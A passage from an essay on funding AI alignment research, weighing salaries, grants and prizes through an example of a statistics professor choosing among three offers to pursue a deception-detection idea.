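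Those researchers changed employers without changing subject, so they could keep using everything they knew. Alignment is also a fairly short move for someone who already trains large models, and pay may be the main obstacle. For an engineer who earns $1 million a year at an AI company, moving to a charity that offers $150,000 and complete freedom to publish would mean an 85% pay cut. The biologists' 25% discount is no reason to expect many people to accept that. The engineer's current employer could offer a move to its safety team on the same salary, but it would then decide what the engineer worked on and might decide what the engineer could publish.

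AI researchers' opinions about safety are limited evidence of what would move them into the field, because people can want more of this work done without wanting to do it themselves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and found broad agreement that research on reducing AI's risks should get more priority. A more useful survey would copy *The Price of Silence* and ask AI researchers to choose between realistic jobs that differ in subject, salary, computing power and freedom to publish. Their choices would still be hypothetical, but they would show whether a funder should spend its next million dollars on salaries or on computers.

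### Three offers to one professor

Suppose the professor of statistics, who earns $180,000 a year, has an idea for detecting deception in AI models that would take three years to develop. She could receive any of three offers.

| Offer | Her income | Her research | If the idea fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $1 million prize that she has a one-in-twenty chance of winning | $50,000 more on average, but most likely nothing | No help until the work is finished | She has three years of weaker publications and no prize |
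| A $600,000 grant over three years | Little or no change | Two junior researchers, or one and some relief from teaching | She returns to statistics with a publication gap |
| A company job at $600,000 a year | $420,000 more each year | Computing and expert colleagues, on problems the company chooses | She keeps the pay but may have no professorship to return to |

The prize is the weakest offer for someone in her position. It is worth about $17,000 a year on average, less than a tenth of her salary, and it doesn't free any of her time. It might tempt her if she had already done most of the work or could enter with a method she had developed for something else. A prize ten times larger would be worth nearly as much as her salary on average, but she would still have a 95% chance of getting nothing.

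The grant costs the funder less than the prize and reduces her risk, because her students and junior colleagues can produce papers while she learns. Its weakness is that, if Myers's results apply to her, she will start drifting back to statistics in the fourth year unless she gets another grant or has come to prefer alignment. The funder could make her more likely to stay by requiring a partner who already works in the field, whose reputation would help her first papers and who would still be there when the money ran out.

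The salary is the only offer that would make her rich. It buys nearly all of her time, but only while somebody keeps paying it. The 2022 proposal to pay leading AI researchers $1 million each for three months has the same weakness more severely, since the money would stop before most of them could write a paper.

All three offers would attract her more if her department respected the work, and a medal for a colleague's alignment paper might do more to earn that respect than a cheque to her would. If the effect in Jin and colleagues' figures is even partly causal, the medal would also keep attracting other people for years afterwards.
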